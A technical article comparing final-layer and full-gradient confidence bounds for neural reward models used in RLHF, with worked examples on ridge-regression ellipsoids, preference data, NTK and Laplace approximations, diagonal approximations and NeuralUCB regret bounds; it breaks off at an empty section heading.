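# Final-layer versus full-gradient confidence bounds for neural reward estimates

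## How confidence bounds are built for a neural reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers of language models usually train it on pairs of responses that human annotators have ranked. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score comes without a margin of error. A confidence bound adds an interval around the score that should contain the true reward with a stated probability.

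Two families of methods take this interval from the theory of linear regression. One uses only the inputs to the network's last layer and treats everything below that layer as known. The other uses the derivative of the score with respect to every weight in the network, which is more complete in theory but takes far more computation.

### Why the error in a score matters

Training a policy (the language model) to get high scores favors responses whose scores are too high by mistake. Moderate errors would mostly average out if people only read the scores. Suppose a hundred responses all have true reward 0, and each score has a random error with standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average, all of it error. During training, the policy selects in the same way from a far larger set of responses.

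*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured the effect, usually called overoptimisation, in a synthetic setting. A fixed "gold" reward model replaced the human annotators, and "proxy" models learned from its labels, so the researchers could compute the true reward of any response. As the policy trained against a proxy, the gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point), and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

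More preference data increases the attainable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that the attainable gain scales roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

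One remedy is to cap K, but the cap restrains the whole policy rather than targeting the responses with uncertain scores. Subtracting a confidence width lowers each score by a multiple of its own uncertainty, so the policy no longer benefits from high scores on unfamiliar responses. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a problem with four possible responses and proves that a policy maximising the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, however many comparisons it has. For a policy that maximises the lower confidence bound, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons. The example shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in language models.

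### Bonus and penalty

Most of the theory of confidence widths comes from work on a different problem, the contextual bandit. In each round, a learner sees a context, picks one of several actions and observes a noisy reward for that action but not for the others. Its regret is the total expected reward it loses over all rounds by not always choosing the best action. RLHF fits this framework if prompts are treated as contexts and responses as actions, as Zhu and colleagues do.

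Bandit algorithms typically add the width to the predicted reward, following the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári) gives the standard form, in which the learner keeps a set of parameter values that are plausible given the data and acts as though the most favourable of them were true. The learner therefore picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Even if that action turns out to be bad, the learner gains data where its estimate was uncertain, which shrinks the bonus there.

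That self-correction depends on fresh feedback. A policy that trains against a frozen reward model gets none, so an overestimated reward stays uncorrected and the policy learns to exploit it. The uncertainty is therefore subtracted from the score in this setting. The width is the same quantity in both uses, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, writes both bounds as score ± β × uncertainty. The bonus is also useful when collecting labels for a reward model. Zhu and colleagues point out that it is best to have annotators label the pair of responses whose difference is most uncertain.

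### The ellipsoid for a linear model

Suppose first that no network is involved. A vector φ(x) of d known features describes each response x, and the true reward is θ⋆ᵀφ(x) for some unknown weight vector θ⋆. The learner has noisy ratings yᵢ = θ⋆ᵀφ(xᵢ) + εᵢ. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero, gives the estimate

θ̂ = A⁻¹ Σ yᵢφ(xᵢ), with A = λI + Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

A is the data matrix. Each training example adds to it along the direction of that example's features, and the regularisation λ > 0 sets the strength of the pull and keeps A invertible. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, get from here to an error bound in a few lines. Substituting the ratings into the estimate gives

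φ(x)ᵀ(θ̂ − θ⋆) = φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹ Σ εᵢφ(xᵢ) − λφ(x)ᵀA⁻¹θ⋆.

The first term on the right is accumulated noise and the second is the bias from shrinking towards zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the inner product that A⁻¹ defines, splits off everything that depends on the new response x:

|φ(x)ᵀθ̂ − φ(x)ᵀθ⋆| ≤ β · √(φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x)).

The square root is the **confidence width** of x. The multiplier β is the same for every response. If the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation R, and θ⋆ has length at most S, then with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds with

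β = R√(2 log(√(det A / det λI) / δ)) + √λ·S.

The bound holds for all sample sizes at once, even when earlier ratings influenced which responses came up next. The second property matters in a bandit because the learner's past determines its data, a dependence that several earlier analyses handled incorrectly. Equivalently, θ⋆ lies in the confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂) ≤ β². The ellipsoid is short along directions that the data covered well and long along the others. In the worst case β grows like √d, up to logarithms, so extra features can widen the bound as well as require more computation.

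A small example shows what the formula does. Let the first feature be a response's length and the second its accuracy, both on some convenient scale. The training set holds twelve responses, every one of them with φ = (1, 1), and their average rating is 1. With λ = 1,

A = [13, 12; 12, 13] and A⁻¹ = (1/25)·[13, −12; −12, 13],

and the estimate comes out at θ̂ = (0.48, 0.48). Long responses were always accurate ones in this data, so the regression splits the credit evenly. For a new response like the old ones, φ = (1, 1), the width is √(2/25) ≈ 0.28. For φ = (1, −1) it is √2 ≈ 1.41, which is exactly what it would have been with no data at all. The twelve ratings pinned down the sum of the two weights and left their difference untouched.

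Suppose a policy samples a very long response with essentially no accuracy, φ = (3, 0). It scores 1.44, against 0.96 for an ordinary good response, so a policy that maximizes the score will switch to padding. The width of the padded response is 2.16. Taking R = 0.5, S = 1 and δ = 0.05 gives β ≈ 2.5. The lower bounds are then about 0.25 for the ordinary response and −4.0 for the padded one, so the penalty reverses the ranking. A bandit algorithm that adds a bonus instead would try the padded response immediately to learn its reward, because its upper bound is 6.9.

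That 6.9 also shows how loose the guaranteed β can be, since a weight vector of length at most 1 cannot give (3, 0) a reward above 3. In applied work, people generally tune β instead of using the guaranteed value.

### Two choices of features

A neural reward model has no fixed list of features, but its last step is usually linear. The score can be written as θᵀφ(x; w), where θ holds the weights of the last linear map (the head), w holds all the weights below it (the representation), and φ(x; w) is the vector that the representation passes to the head. The simplest approach is to use φ in the formulas above as if it were a given feature vector. Methods that do this are called *neural-linear*, after the Neural Linear algorithm. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) tested that algorithm, building on earlier work by Snoek and others.

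Riquelme and colleagues fit a Bayesian linear regression on the last hidden layer's output. In every round they sample θ from the posterior and choose the action with the highest predicted reward under that θ, without using the network's own output weights. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) uses the explicit bonus β√(φᵀA⁻¹φ) instead. Both algorithms update the regression after every observation but retrain the network only occasionally. Retraining changes φ, so the feature vectors already in A no longer match the current network. Riquelme and colleagues pass all past data through the new network and rebuild the regression, whereas Xu and colleagues leave the old feature vectors in A unchanged.

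The alternative is to treat every weight as uncertain. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) introduced this method, called NeuralUCB, in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*. Its feature vector is g(x), the gradient of the score with respect to all the weights, both θ and w. An entry of g(x) is large if a small change in the corresponding weight would change the score of x a lot. NeuralUCB builds a matrix Z from the gradients of past examples, just as the linear model builds A from features, and uses √(g(x)ᵀZ⁻¹g(x)) as the width. The original formulas for Z and the width also include a division by m, the number of units in a hidden layer, to offset a factor of √m in the definition of the network. Here, g denotes the gradient after that rescaling.

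| | Final-layer width | Gradient width |
|---|---|---|
| Features | φ(x), input to the head | g(x), derivatives of the score in all weights |
| Data matrix | A = λI + Σ φφᵀ | Z = λI + Σ ggᵀ |
| Confidence width | √(φᵀA⁻¹φ) | √(gᵀZ⁻¹g) |
| Weights treated as uncertain | θ | θ and w |
| Matrix entries, for 4,096 final-layer features and 4 billion weights | about 17 million | about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The symbols λ and β mean the same thing in both columns, but a value that suits one column may not suit the other. The derivative of θᵀφ with respect to θ is φ, so the final-layer features are one block of g.

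### Preferences instead of ratings

So far every training example has been a rating. Annotators of language-model responses mostly say which of two responses they prefer, and reward models learn from that by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that for a prompt x,

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward gap of 1 means that annotators choose the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every response's reward would leave them unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore determine the absolute level of the reward.

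With a linear head, the gap is θᵀ(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)). Each comparison therefore informs the estimate only along the difference Δ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), and the data matrix becomes A = λI + Σ ΔΔᵀ. The same substitution turns Z into a sum over differences of gradients. Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding ellipsoid bound, though they average over comparisons instead of summing, which only rescales λ. The bound has the same form as the one for ratings, except that the noise part of β is multiplied by a factor that depends on how flat the sigmoid can get. When one response is far better than the other, the label is nearly certain and carries little information about the size of the gap. If rewards can reach ±5, the factor is about 150. Zhu and colleagues also assume that φ is known and fixed. They say in a footnote that this is for simplicity, since real reward-model training may also adjust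 φ.

A single response can have a very large width even when the data are enough to tell which of two responses is better, and subtracting a reference vector from its features can fix this. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses, φ(a) = (1, 1) and φ(b) = (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparisons between them provide no information about the first feature. Suppose there are a hundred comparisons and λ = 0.01. The matrix then has 0.01 and 100.01 on its diagonal, and the width of φ(a) is about 10. This width grows without limit as λ goes to zero. With b as the reference, the width of φ(a) − φ(b) is about 0.1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

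Not all published methods for language models follow this advice. *RewardUQ* builds its matrix from differences but then computes a width for each response separately, and it bounds a preference by comparing the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. In the example, this makes the uncertainty about the gap roughly 10 + 10 = 20, whereas the width of the difference is 0.1.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) instead sums its final-layer matrix over single responses, chosen and rejected alike, as though each had received a rating. Applied to the same hundred comparisons, this matrix gives the direction (1, 0) a width of about 0.1, because the first feature was present in every response. The matrix of differences gives it a width of 10, because the comparisons contain no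 information about that direction. A new response with φ = (2, 0) differs from b only in this direction, so the single-response matrix would wrongly treat the reward gap between them as well known. Zhang and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response when they train the policy, which removes the arbitrary level of the reward but does not add the missing information to the matrix. Experiments would be needed to show how much this matters for real embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions and far more varied pairs.

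### The neural tangent kernel, the Laplace approximation and LoRA

A network's score is not linear in its weights, so applying a linear formula to its gradients needs justification. The usual justification relies on the neural tangent kernel, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), by Arthur Jacot and colleagues, introduced. The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients, g(x)ᵀg(x′). It changes during training in an ordinary network, but Jacot and colleagues proved that it settles to a fixed kernel as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) recounts that this fixed kernel depends only on the number of layers. Training an infinitely wide network is then equivalent to fitting a linear model whose features are the gradients at the start of training, so the ellipsoid argument applies. Real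 networks have layers of finite width and their gradients change during training, so the argument is only approximate for them, and it is uncertain how good the approximation is.

The Laplace approximation, which comes from Bayesian statistics, leads to similar formulas. It describes the uncertainty in the weights by a Gaussian centred on their trained values, whose inverse covariance is the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. The weights are therefore more uncertain in directions where the loss is flatter. For a linear head and preference data, the Hessian is the difference matrix with a weight on each comparison. This weight is 0.25 for a pair the model scores as tied and about 0.045 for a pair it separates by 3 points. *RewardUQ* drops these weights because they change with every update of θ, so the whole sum would have to be recomputed each time. To include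 weights below the head, the *linearised* Laplace approximation replaces the network by its first-order expansion around the trained weights, so that a small change in the weights shifts the score by g(x)ᵀ times that change. The standard deviation of the score is then √(g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(x)), with H the Hessian. Practitioners usually approximate H by a regularised sum of products of gradients, which has the form of Z. The result is essentially NeuralUCB's width, but it is a posterior standard deviation with no guarantee of coverage. The method can be applied to the head of any trained network without retraining, but it then leaves out uncertainty about the features. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this limitation in its survey of such methods.

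LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a large model by training relatively few weights. It freezes each chosen weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable weights, 256 times fewer than the 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA is attractive for computing confidence widths because adapters sit throughout the network, so the gradient with respect to their weights has far fewer entries than the full g but still covers layers below the head. Researchers have applied Laplace approximations to LoRA adapters as well as to linear heads, and others train several adapters on one frozen model and use the spread of their scores as the uncertainty.

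## What is lost when the representation is treated as known

The final-layer features are one block of the gradient, so it is possible to write down exactly what a final-layer method leaves out. Differentiating the score θᵀφ(x; w) with respect to all the weights gives

g(x) = (φ(x), h(x)),

where h(x) is the derivative in the representation weights w. If the weights change by small amounts δθ and δw, the score changes by about φ(x)ᵀδθ + h(x)ᵀδw. A final-layer method assumes that δw is zero.

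The similarity between two inputs splits in the same way:

g(x)ᵀg(x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) + h(x)ᵀh(x′).

The left side is the neural tangent kernel. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) call the φ term the conjugate kernel. The split also holds for the feature differences used with preference data.

The derivative of the score with respect to a weight is the activation entering that weight, multiplied by the score's sensitivity to the weight's output. The h block, h(x), therefore contains rescaled copies of the activations in every layer below the head, down to the raw input, so it can still reflect a property of the response that the upper layers have discarded.

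### Why the gradient width is never smaller

For any direction u in weight space, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (gᵀu)² ≤ (gᵀZ⁻¹g)(uᵀZu), with equality at u = Z⁻¹g. Therefore

gᵀZ⁻¹g = max over u of (gᵀu)² / (uᵀZu).

The numerator measures how much a move along u changes the score of x. The denominator measures how much the same move changes the scores of the training examples, and adds a penalty λ‖u‖² on the move's length. The width is large when some change to the weights would alter the score of x but barely affect the fit to the training data.

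If only the head can change, then u = (a, 0). The numerator becomes (φᵀa)², and the denominator becomes aᵀAa because the head block of Z is A = λI + Σφφᵀ. The maximum over a is φᵀA⁻¹φ, the squared final-layer width. Restricting the directions cannot increase the maximum, so the gradient width is at least as large as the final-layer width for every input.

The argument needs the same λ in both matrices. In practice people tune λ separately for each method, and then the order can flip.

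Inverting Z block by block gives the size of the gap as well:

gᵀZ⁻¹g = φᵀA⁻¹φ + rᵀS⁻¹r, with r = h(x) − CᵀA⁻¹φ(x).

Here C = Σφᵢhᵢᵀ and S = λI + Σhᵢhᵢᵀ − CᵀA⁻¹C. The vector CᵀA⁻¹φ(x) is the ridge-regression prediction of h(x) from φ(x), fitted on the training examples, so r is the part of h(x) that the final-layer features do not predict. The extra uncertainty is large when r is large in directions the training data covered poorly.

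The larger width from the full gradient can help only if its ratio to the final-layer width varies from input to input, and it helps most if the two widths rank inputs differently. If the gradient width were 1.3 times the final-layer width for every response, multiplying β by 1.3 in the final-layer method would reproduce the gradient method's bounds exactly. Since people tune β anyway, the extra computation would bring no benefit.

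### A network with three weights

A very small network shows how that can happen. Let the input have two coordinates and let the score be

v · relu(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂),

where relu(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. The head is the single weight v, and the final-layer feature is φ(x) = relu(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Suppose training has ended at v = 1 and w = (1, 0), with four training points, all at (1, 0), and λ = 1. When the unit is on, the gradient is g(x) = (φ(x), x₁, x₂). When it is off, the gradient is zero.

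| Input | φ | g | Final-layer width | Gradient width | Gradient width, diagonal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.632 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 1, 3) | 0.447 | 3.04 | 3.07 |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the training point the two widths differ by 5%, which tuning would correct. The final-layer width is the same at (1, 3), because the trained feature ignores x₂ and so has the same value there as at the training inputs. The gradient width at (1, 3) is more than six times larger. This larger width is justified, because the weights w = (1, 0.5) fit the four training points as well as w = (1, 0) but give (1, 3) a score of 2.5 instead of 1.

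The problem is worse for comparisons. The difference between the features of (1, 3) and (1, 0) is zero, so a final-layer method gives the reward gap between them a width of zero and treats the tie as certain. The gradient difference is (0, 0, 3), with a width of 3.

At (−1, 3) both widths are zero. The unit is off, and a small enough change to any of the three weights leaves it off, so the gradient is zero. In a network with thousands of units, it would be very unusual for all of them to be off at once, but each unit that is off contributes nothing to the gradient, however unfamiliar the input, so the full-gradient width can also miss uncertainty.

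Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, propose a compromise that requires only as much computation at prediction time as a final-layer method. They fit a linear map from φ to h on the training data, replace h(x) with its prediction from φ(x), and compute the width from the result. They prove that this width is never smaller than the ordinary final-layer width. It can also change the ranking of inputs, because the method stretches some directions of feature space more than others.

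But the enriched width is still a function of φ(x) alone. In the three-weight example it is 0.471 at both (1, 0) and (1, 3), whereas the gradient width is 0.471 at the first point and 3.04 at the second. The map from φ to h fits the four training points exactly, so checking its fit there would not reveal the problem. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues allow for this in their error bound, which has one term for the training inputs and another for the test inputs. They find that a few directions account for most of the neural tangent kernel in two small networks, so they expect both errors to be small. They also point out that this concentration does not by itself ensure that the important directions can be recovered from the final-layer features.

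### What the diagonal approximation does

The full matrix Z is far too big to store for a large network. A common workaround is to keep only its diagonal, as Zhou and colleagues did in their NeuralUCB experiments. In the three-weight example, the resulting error is modest. The width at the familiar point rises from 0.471 to 0.632 and the width at (1, 3) hardly changes, so the ratio between them falls from 6.4 to 4.9.

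With many correlated weights it can be much worse. Take p features that always have the same value, and n observations in which all of them equal 1. There is really only one feature here, copied p times. For another input of the same kind, the squared widths are

exact: p/(λ + np), diagonal: p/(λ + n).

With p = 1,000, n = 100 and λ = 1, these are 0.01 for the exact matrix and 9.9 for the diagonal. The exact matrix reflects the fact that a hundred observations have determined the sum of the thousand weights. The diagonal treats each weight as a separate unknown and adds up their thousand uncertainties.

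The diagonal approximation inflates the widths of some inputs more than others, so rescaling β cannot correct it. Suppose we add a feature that was zero throughout training, and consider an input that has only this feature, with value 1. Its width is 1 under either matrix. The exact width of the familiar input is 0.1, so the novel input is correctly ten times as uncertain. Under the diagonal approximation, the familiar input has a width of 3.15, so an input of a kind the network has seen a hundred times ranks as more uncertain than one it has never seen.

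The error can also go the other way. In the earlier example of length and accuracy, the exact widths were 0.28 for the familiar φ = (1, 1) and 1.41 for φ = (1, −1). Using only the diagonal of the data matrix gives 0.39 for both, because it drops the off-diagonal entries, which showed that length and accuracy had always gone together. A poor result for a diagonal gradient method is therefore weak evidence against gradient features themselves.

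### Features trained only to predict

The three-weight network has hand-picked weights, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces features with the same defect. Several papers from 2019 and 2020 examined that question on small problems.

Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, tested networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units on the UCI datasets, a public collection of small regression problems. They also used "gap" versions of these datasets, which remove a region of inputs from the training data and test inside it. They first trained the whole network to predict, with a penalty on large weights, and then ran Bayesian regression on the final-layer features. This worked reasonably well on the ordinary test splits, but in the gaps of some datasets, notably "energy" and "naval", it failed badly, with predictions that were both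 wrong and confident. They argue that it failed because this kind of training gives the network no reason to learn features useful for uncertainty away from the data.

Their remedy was to choose the features by marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over all plausible head weights rather than at the single best setting. A version with a penalty on the weights did worst of all the models on the gap datasets, while another, which put a prior on the noise level and tuned the prior's parameters by an automated search, did best by a wide margin. Without tuning, every two-layer model became significantly worse on at least one of the ordinary datasets, which removes some of the method's appeal as a low-compute option.

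Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, object to the yardstick in that benchmark. Ober and Rasmussen scored models by the log-likelihood of the test data, which also rewards a model whose prediction happens to be right inside the gap. Thakur and colleagues show two models with nearly the same test log-likelihood, only one of which becomes less certain in the gap. They argue that all the usual training objectives have this problem:

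- With a penalty on large weights, features that vary inside the gap cost something and do nothing for the fit, so training discourages them.
- Without the penalty, it is down to the random starting weights whether the features vary there.
- Marginal likelihood without a penalty can be increased just by scaling the features up and the head down. Adding the penalty stops this, but brings back the pressure against varied features.

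Their remedy, called LUNA, attaches several temporary heads to the same representation. Training fits every head to the data and also pushes the heads to differ in how their scores change with the input. For each pair of heads, the penalty is the squared cosine similarity between the gradients of their outputs with respect to the input. The heads can differ in this way only if the shared features allow it, so the representation has to keep directions that are not needed for prediction alone. The temporary heads are then discarded, and Bayesian regression on the features proceeds as usual.

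Thakur and colleagues then measured how much the model's uncertainty rose inside the gap, relative to regions with data. Across six gap datasets, an ordinary neural-linear model's uncertainty changed by between −7% and +24%, and only one of the rises exceeded its standard deviation. With LUNA, uncertainty rose clearly on five of the six, by between 29% and 416%, although the 416% rise had a standard deviation of 198 points. A plain ensemble of separately trained networks also showed a clear rise on five.

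In another experiment, they froze the features after training on data with a gap, then refitted only the head on data from inside the gap. LUNA features adapted easily, but ordinary features struggled to fit the new data even when there were many of them. The ordinary features lacked directions that the head needed, and no formula applied to the head could have restored them.

These experiments offer only a hint about gradient features. On a one-dimensional cubic function with a gap, the linearised Laplace approximation, whose width is essentially the gradient width, matched the two methods that Thakur and colleagues treat as the gold standard. They left this approximation out of the tests on real data because it would not scale to larger networks.

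In *BaCOUn*, Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2020), from the same Harvard group, found a similar failure in classifiers. A network that only has to separate two classes can do so with a boundary between them, so its features may be unable to express a boundary that encloses the data. To check this, they trained a classifier to high accuracy and found that a second, simple classifier could not tell from the features alone whether an input came from outside the training distribution. When they trained the same kind of network to predict both the class and whether the input came from outside the distribution, the features did carry that information, which showed that the architecture could represent it but the usual objective did not require it to.

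One remedy is to train the network on artificial outliers. A generative model learns the distribution of the training data and produces points at its edge, the network learns to classify these points as an extra class, and a Bayesian logistic regression on the resulting features estimates the uncertainty. In a test on wine ratings, a model trained on two of the quality grades was more uncertain about wines from the grades it had not seen. In the same study, treating all the weights as uncertain did not prevent overconfidence far from the data when the fully Bayesian network used a crude variational approximation. The quality of the approximation therefore matters, as well as the number of weights it covers.

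A simpler response is to keep the features unchanged and weaken the regularisation. Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, prove that the final-layer variance is proportional to a penalty for extrapolation. The penalty is found by approximating the new feature vector as a weighted combination of the training feature vectors, and it counts both large weights and whatever remains unexplained. How heavily the unexplained part counts depends on a parameter α, which plays the role of 1/λ. Training examples can always be built from each other, so the training data provide little information about the right α, and Fiedler and Lucia raise it using separate validation data. This helps when an unfamiliar input has unfamiliar features, but not for (1, 3) in the three-weight network, whose feature is identical to that of the training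 points at every α. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, a thesis that extends the LUNA work, found that ordinary neural-linear models captured gap uncertainty only inconsistently, even at higher α.

### The reply from pretrained features

The networks that failed on the gap datasets were small and learned their features from scratch, often from a few hundred examples. A reward model usually starts from a language model trained to predict a large amount of text. Its representation has to carry information about topic, style, length, factual content and much else, mostly unrelated to the preference data. If x₂ is, for example, the presence of citations, the final-layer features probably still reflect it, in which case a final-layer width can respond to it.

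Experiments on larger networks give some support for this. *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) applied four standard uncertainty methods to the last layer of deep image classifiers, and its results suggest "limited value in adding multiple uncertainty layers" on top of high-level representations. Later papers disagree about what it shows. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites it as showing that dropout in the last layer recovers only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network. Wilson and colleagues cite it as showing comparable performance, and they found no significant difference between the two kinds of width in their own work on a pretrained GPT-2.

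The reply is plausible, but fine-tuning on preferences changes the representation, and the preference loss does nothing to preserve features that weren't needed to fit the training comparisons. A weight penalty may even weaken them. The size of this effect probably depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts and how many layers it changes. If the developer freezes the representation and trains only the head, then w is fixed and the final-layer width covers all the weights that the preference data could have changed, but the width still cannot reflect anything that the frozen features omit.

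### Errors that neither width measures

Switching from final-layer features to gradients adds the first-order effect of uncertainty in w. Some other sources of error stay outside both formulas.

Neither width measures how noisy the labels are for a particular response, because neither formula contains the labels. In the three-weight example, ratings of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 2, 0, 2 have the same average and lead to the same fit, so they give the same widths. The noise level enters only through β, which is the same for every response. Disagreement about a response therefore doesn't widen its interval, and with enough data the width goes to zero even if annotators still disagree. This is correct for estimating the average reward, but anyone who wants to measure disagreement has to estimate it separately.

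A systematically wrong preference model is more dangerous. If annotators consistently rate padded responses half a point too high, more ratings narrow the interval around a value that is wrong by 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong even when every label is sincere. If half of the annotators prefer response A to response B 95% of the time and the other half prefer B just as strongly, the model fits a reward gap of zero, and the interval around zero narrows as labels are added, although the gap is about 3 for one group and −3 for the other.

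Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a general defect of current uncertainty estimates, which capture parts of a prediction's variance but not its bias. Their bias term includes errors from the training procedure. In one experiment they trained an ensemble of networks on a curve that oscillates quickly in one region, where the data had almost no noise. Regularisation made all the networks miss the oscillations in a similar way, so the ensemble's estimate of model uncertainty was low and the error appeared in its estimate of data noise instead. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that if the spread of a model's predictions is calibrated in the sense the paper defines, that spread cannot also encode bias. It is less pessimistic than Jiménez and colleagues, and holds that such models can still be trusted locally where the calibration condition is met.

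The last source of error is a change in the features beyond first order. In the three-weight network, both widths and the score are zero at the input (−1, 3). But the weights w = (1, 0.5), which also fit the training data, turn the unit on and give a score of 0.5. The gradient at the trained weights does not reflect this, because the unit turns on only once w₂ passes 1/3. Large networks have many such alternative weights, and retraining from a different random start or with the data in a different order can end at one of them. Jiménez and colleagues call this procedural uncertainty and note that it can remain even with unlimited data. An ensemble of separately trained networks captures some of it, but requires training the model several times.

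## What the regret theorems prove

A confidence width is a valid bound only if the true reward lies within β widths of the score. A few lines of algebra prove this condition for a linear model with known features. For neural networks, the guarantees come mostly from bandit theory, where proofs usually aim to bound regret and construct a confidence ellipsoid as an intermediate step. The ellipsoid could carry over to a frozen reward model, but the regret bound does not, because it depends on the learner collecting new data.

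### The proof for NeuralUCB

In each of T rounds the learner sees K inputs, one per action, so there are TK inputs in all. Zhou and colleagues allow the true reward r⋆(x) to be any function with values between 0 and 1. Their proof turns the network into a linear model and then applies the existing theory for linear models.

A very wide network is almost linear in its weights near their initial values. The initial weights are random but arranged so that the score is zero for every input. After training, the score is therefore close to g₀(x)ᵀu, where g₀(x) is the gradient at the initial weights and u is √m times the change in the weights, to match the rescaling of g. The approximation error shrinks like m^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors.

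The true reward can be written in the same form. The network has far more weights than there are inputs, so the TK equations g₀(xᵢ)ᵀu⋆ = r⋆(xᵢ) have a solution as long as the gradients are linearly independent. Let G be the matrix of neural tangent kernel values between all pairs of inputs, and let **r** be the list of their true rewards. The shortest solution has length about √(**r**ᵀG⁻¹**r**). The vector u⋆ is a tool for the proof, not a set of "true" weights. It reproduces the reward only on these TK inputs, so the guarantee covers a response that a policy generates later only if that response was counted among the TK from the start.

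Because the reward is linear in g₀, the ellipsoid argument of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applies, where S is now an upper bound on the length of u⋆. NeuralUCB computes its widths from current gradients instead of initial ones, and the proof accounts for the difference with additional terms that vanish as m grows.

What remains is to add up the regret. Because the learner picks the input with the highest upper bound, it loses at most about 2β times the chosen input's width in each round. Each choice also adds to Z and so shrinks the widths of similar inputs. The squared widths over all rounds therefore sum to at most 2 log(det Z / det λI). A crude bound on this logarithm grows with the number of weights, which would make the result useless. Zhou and colleagues bound it by D = log det(I + G/λ), which depends on the inputs and not on the size of the network. With probability at least 1 −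 δ,

regret ≤ 3√T · √(D + 2) · [R√(D + 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2√λ·S] + 1,

plus a term for incomplete training that vanishes with enough gradient steps. R is the noise level, as before.

The theorem has two main conditions. The smallest eigenvalue of G must be at least some λ₀ > 0, which holds if no two inputs are parallel. The layer width m must also exceed a polynomial in T, K, the depth L and 1/λ₀. One of the lemmas requires m to be at least of order T⁷L²¹/λ⁷. For a thousand rounds and λ = 1, the T⁷ factor alone is 10²¹. Zhou and colleagues say this requirement is probably not tight, and their experiments used layers of 20 and 100 units.

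### Effective dimension

The **effective dimension** is D divided by a logarithm:

d̃ = log det(I + G/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

The numerator is Σ log(1 + μᵢ/λ), where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. An eigenvalue much smaller than λ adds almost nothing, so d̃ roughly counts the directions in which the inputs differ by more than the regularisation. With S and λ held constant, the regret bound is d̃√T up to logarithmic factors.

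Suppose that λ = 1 and that every input has kernel value 1 with itself. The effective dimension then depends on how similar the inputs are to each other:

| Inputs | TK = 1,000 | TK = 10,000 | TK = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nearly identical | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten equal groups, nearly identical within a group and unrelated across groups | 6.7 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| All unrelated | 100 | 753 | 6,021 |

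With ten actions per round, 10,000 inputs correspond to 1,000 rounds, and regret over those rounds cannot exceed 1,000 because rewards lie between 0 and 1. For unrelated inputs, d̃√T is about 24,000, so the bound is vacuous. It gets worse with more rounds because d̃ grows almost as fast as T.

The ten groups are a much easier case, and here the bound does have the right growth rate, but it is still very loose. If the groups have true rewards 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, with R = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, then S is about 2.8, and the full bound first drops below the trivial limit T at around 135,000 rounds.

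### When the bound is empty

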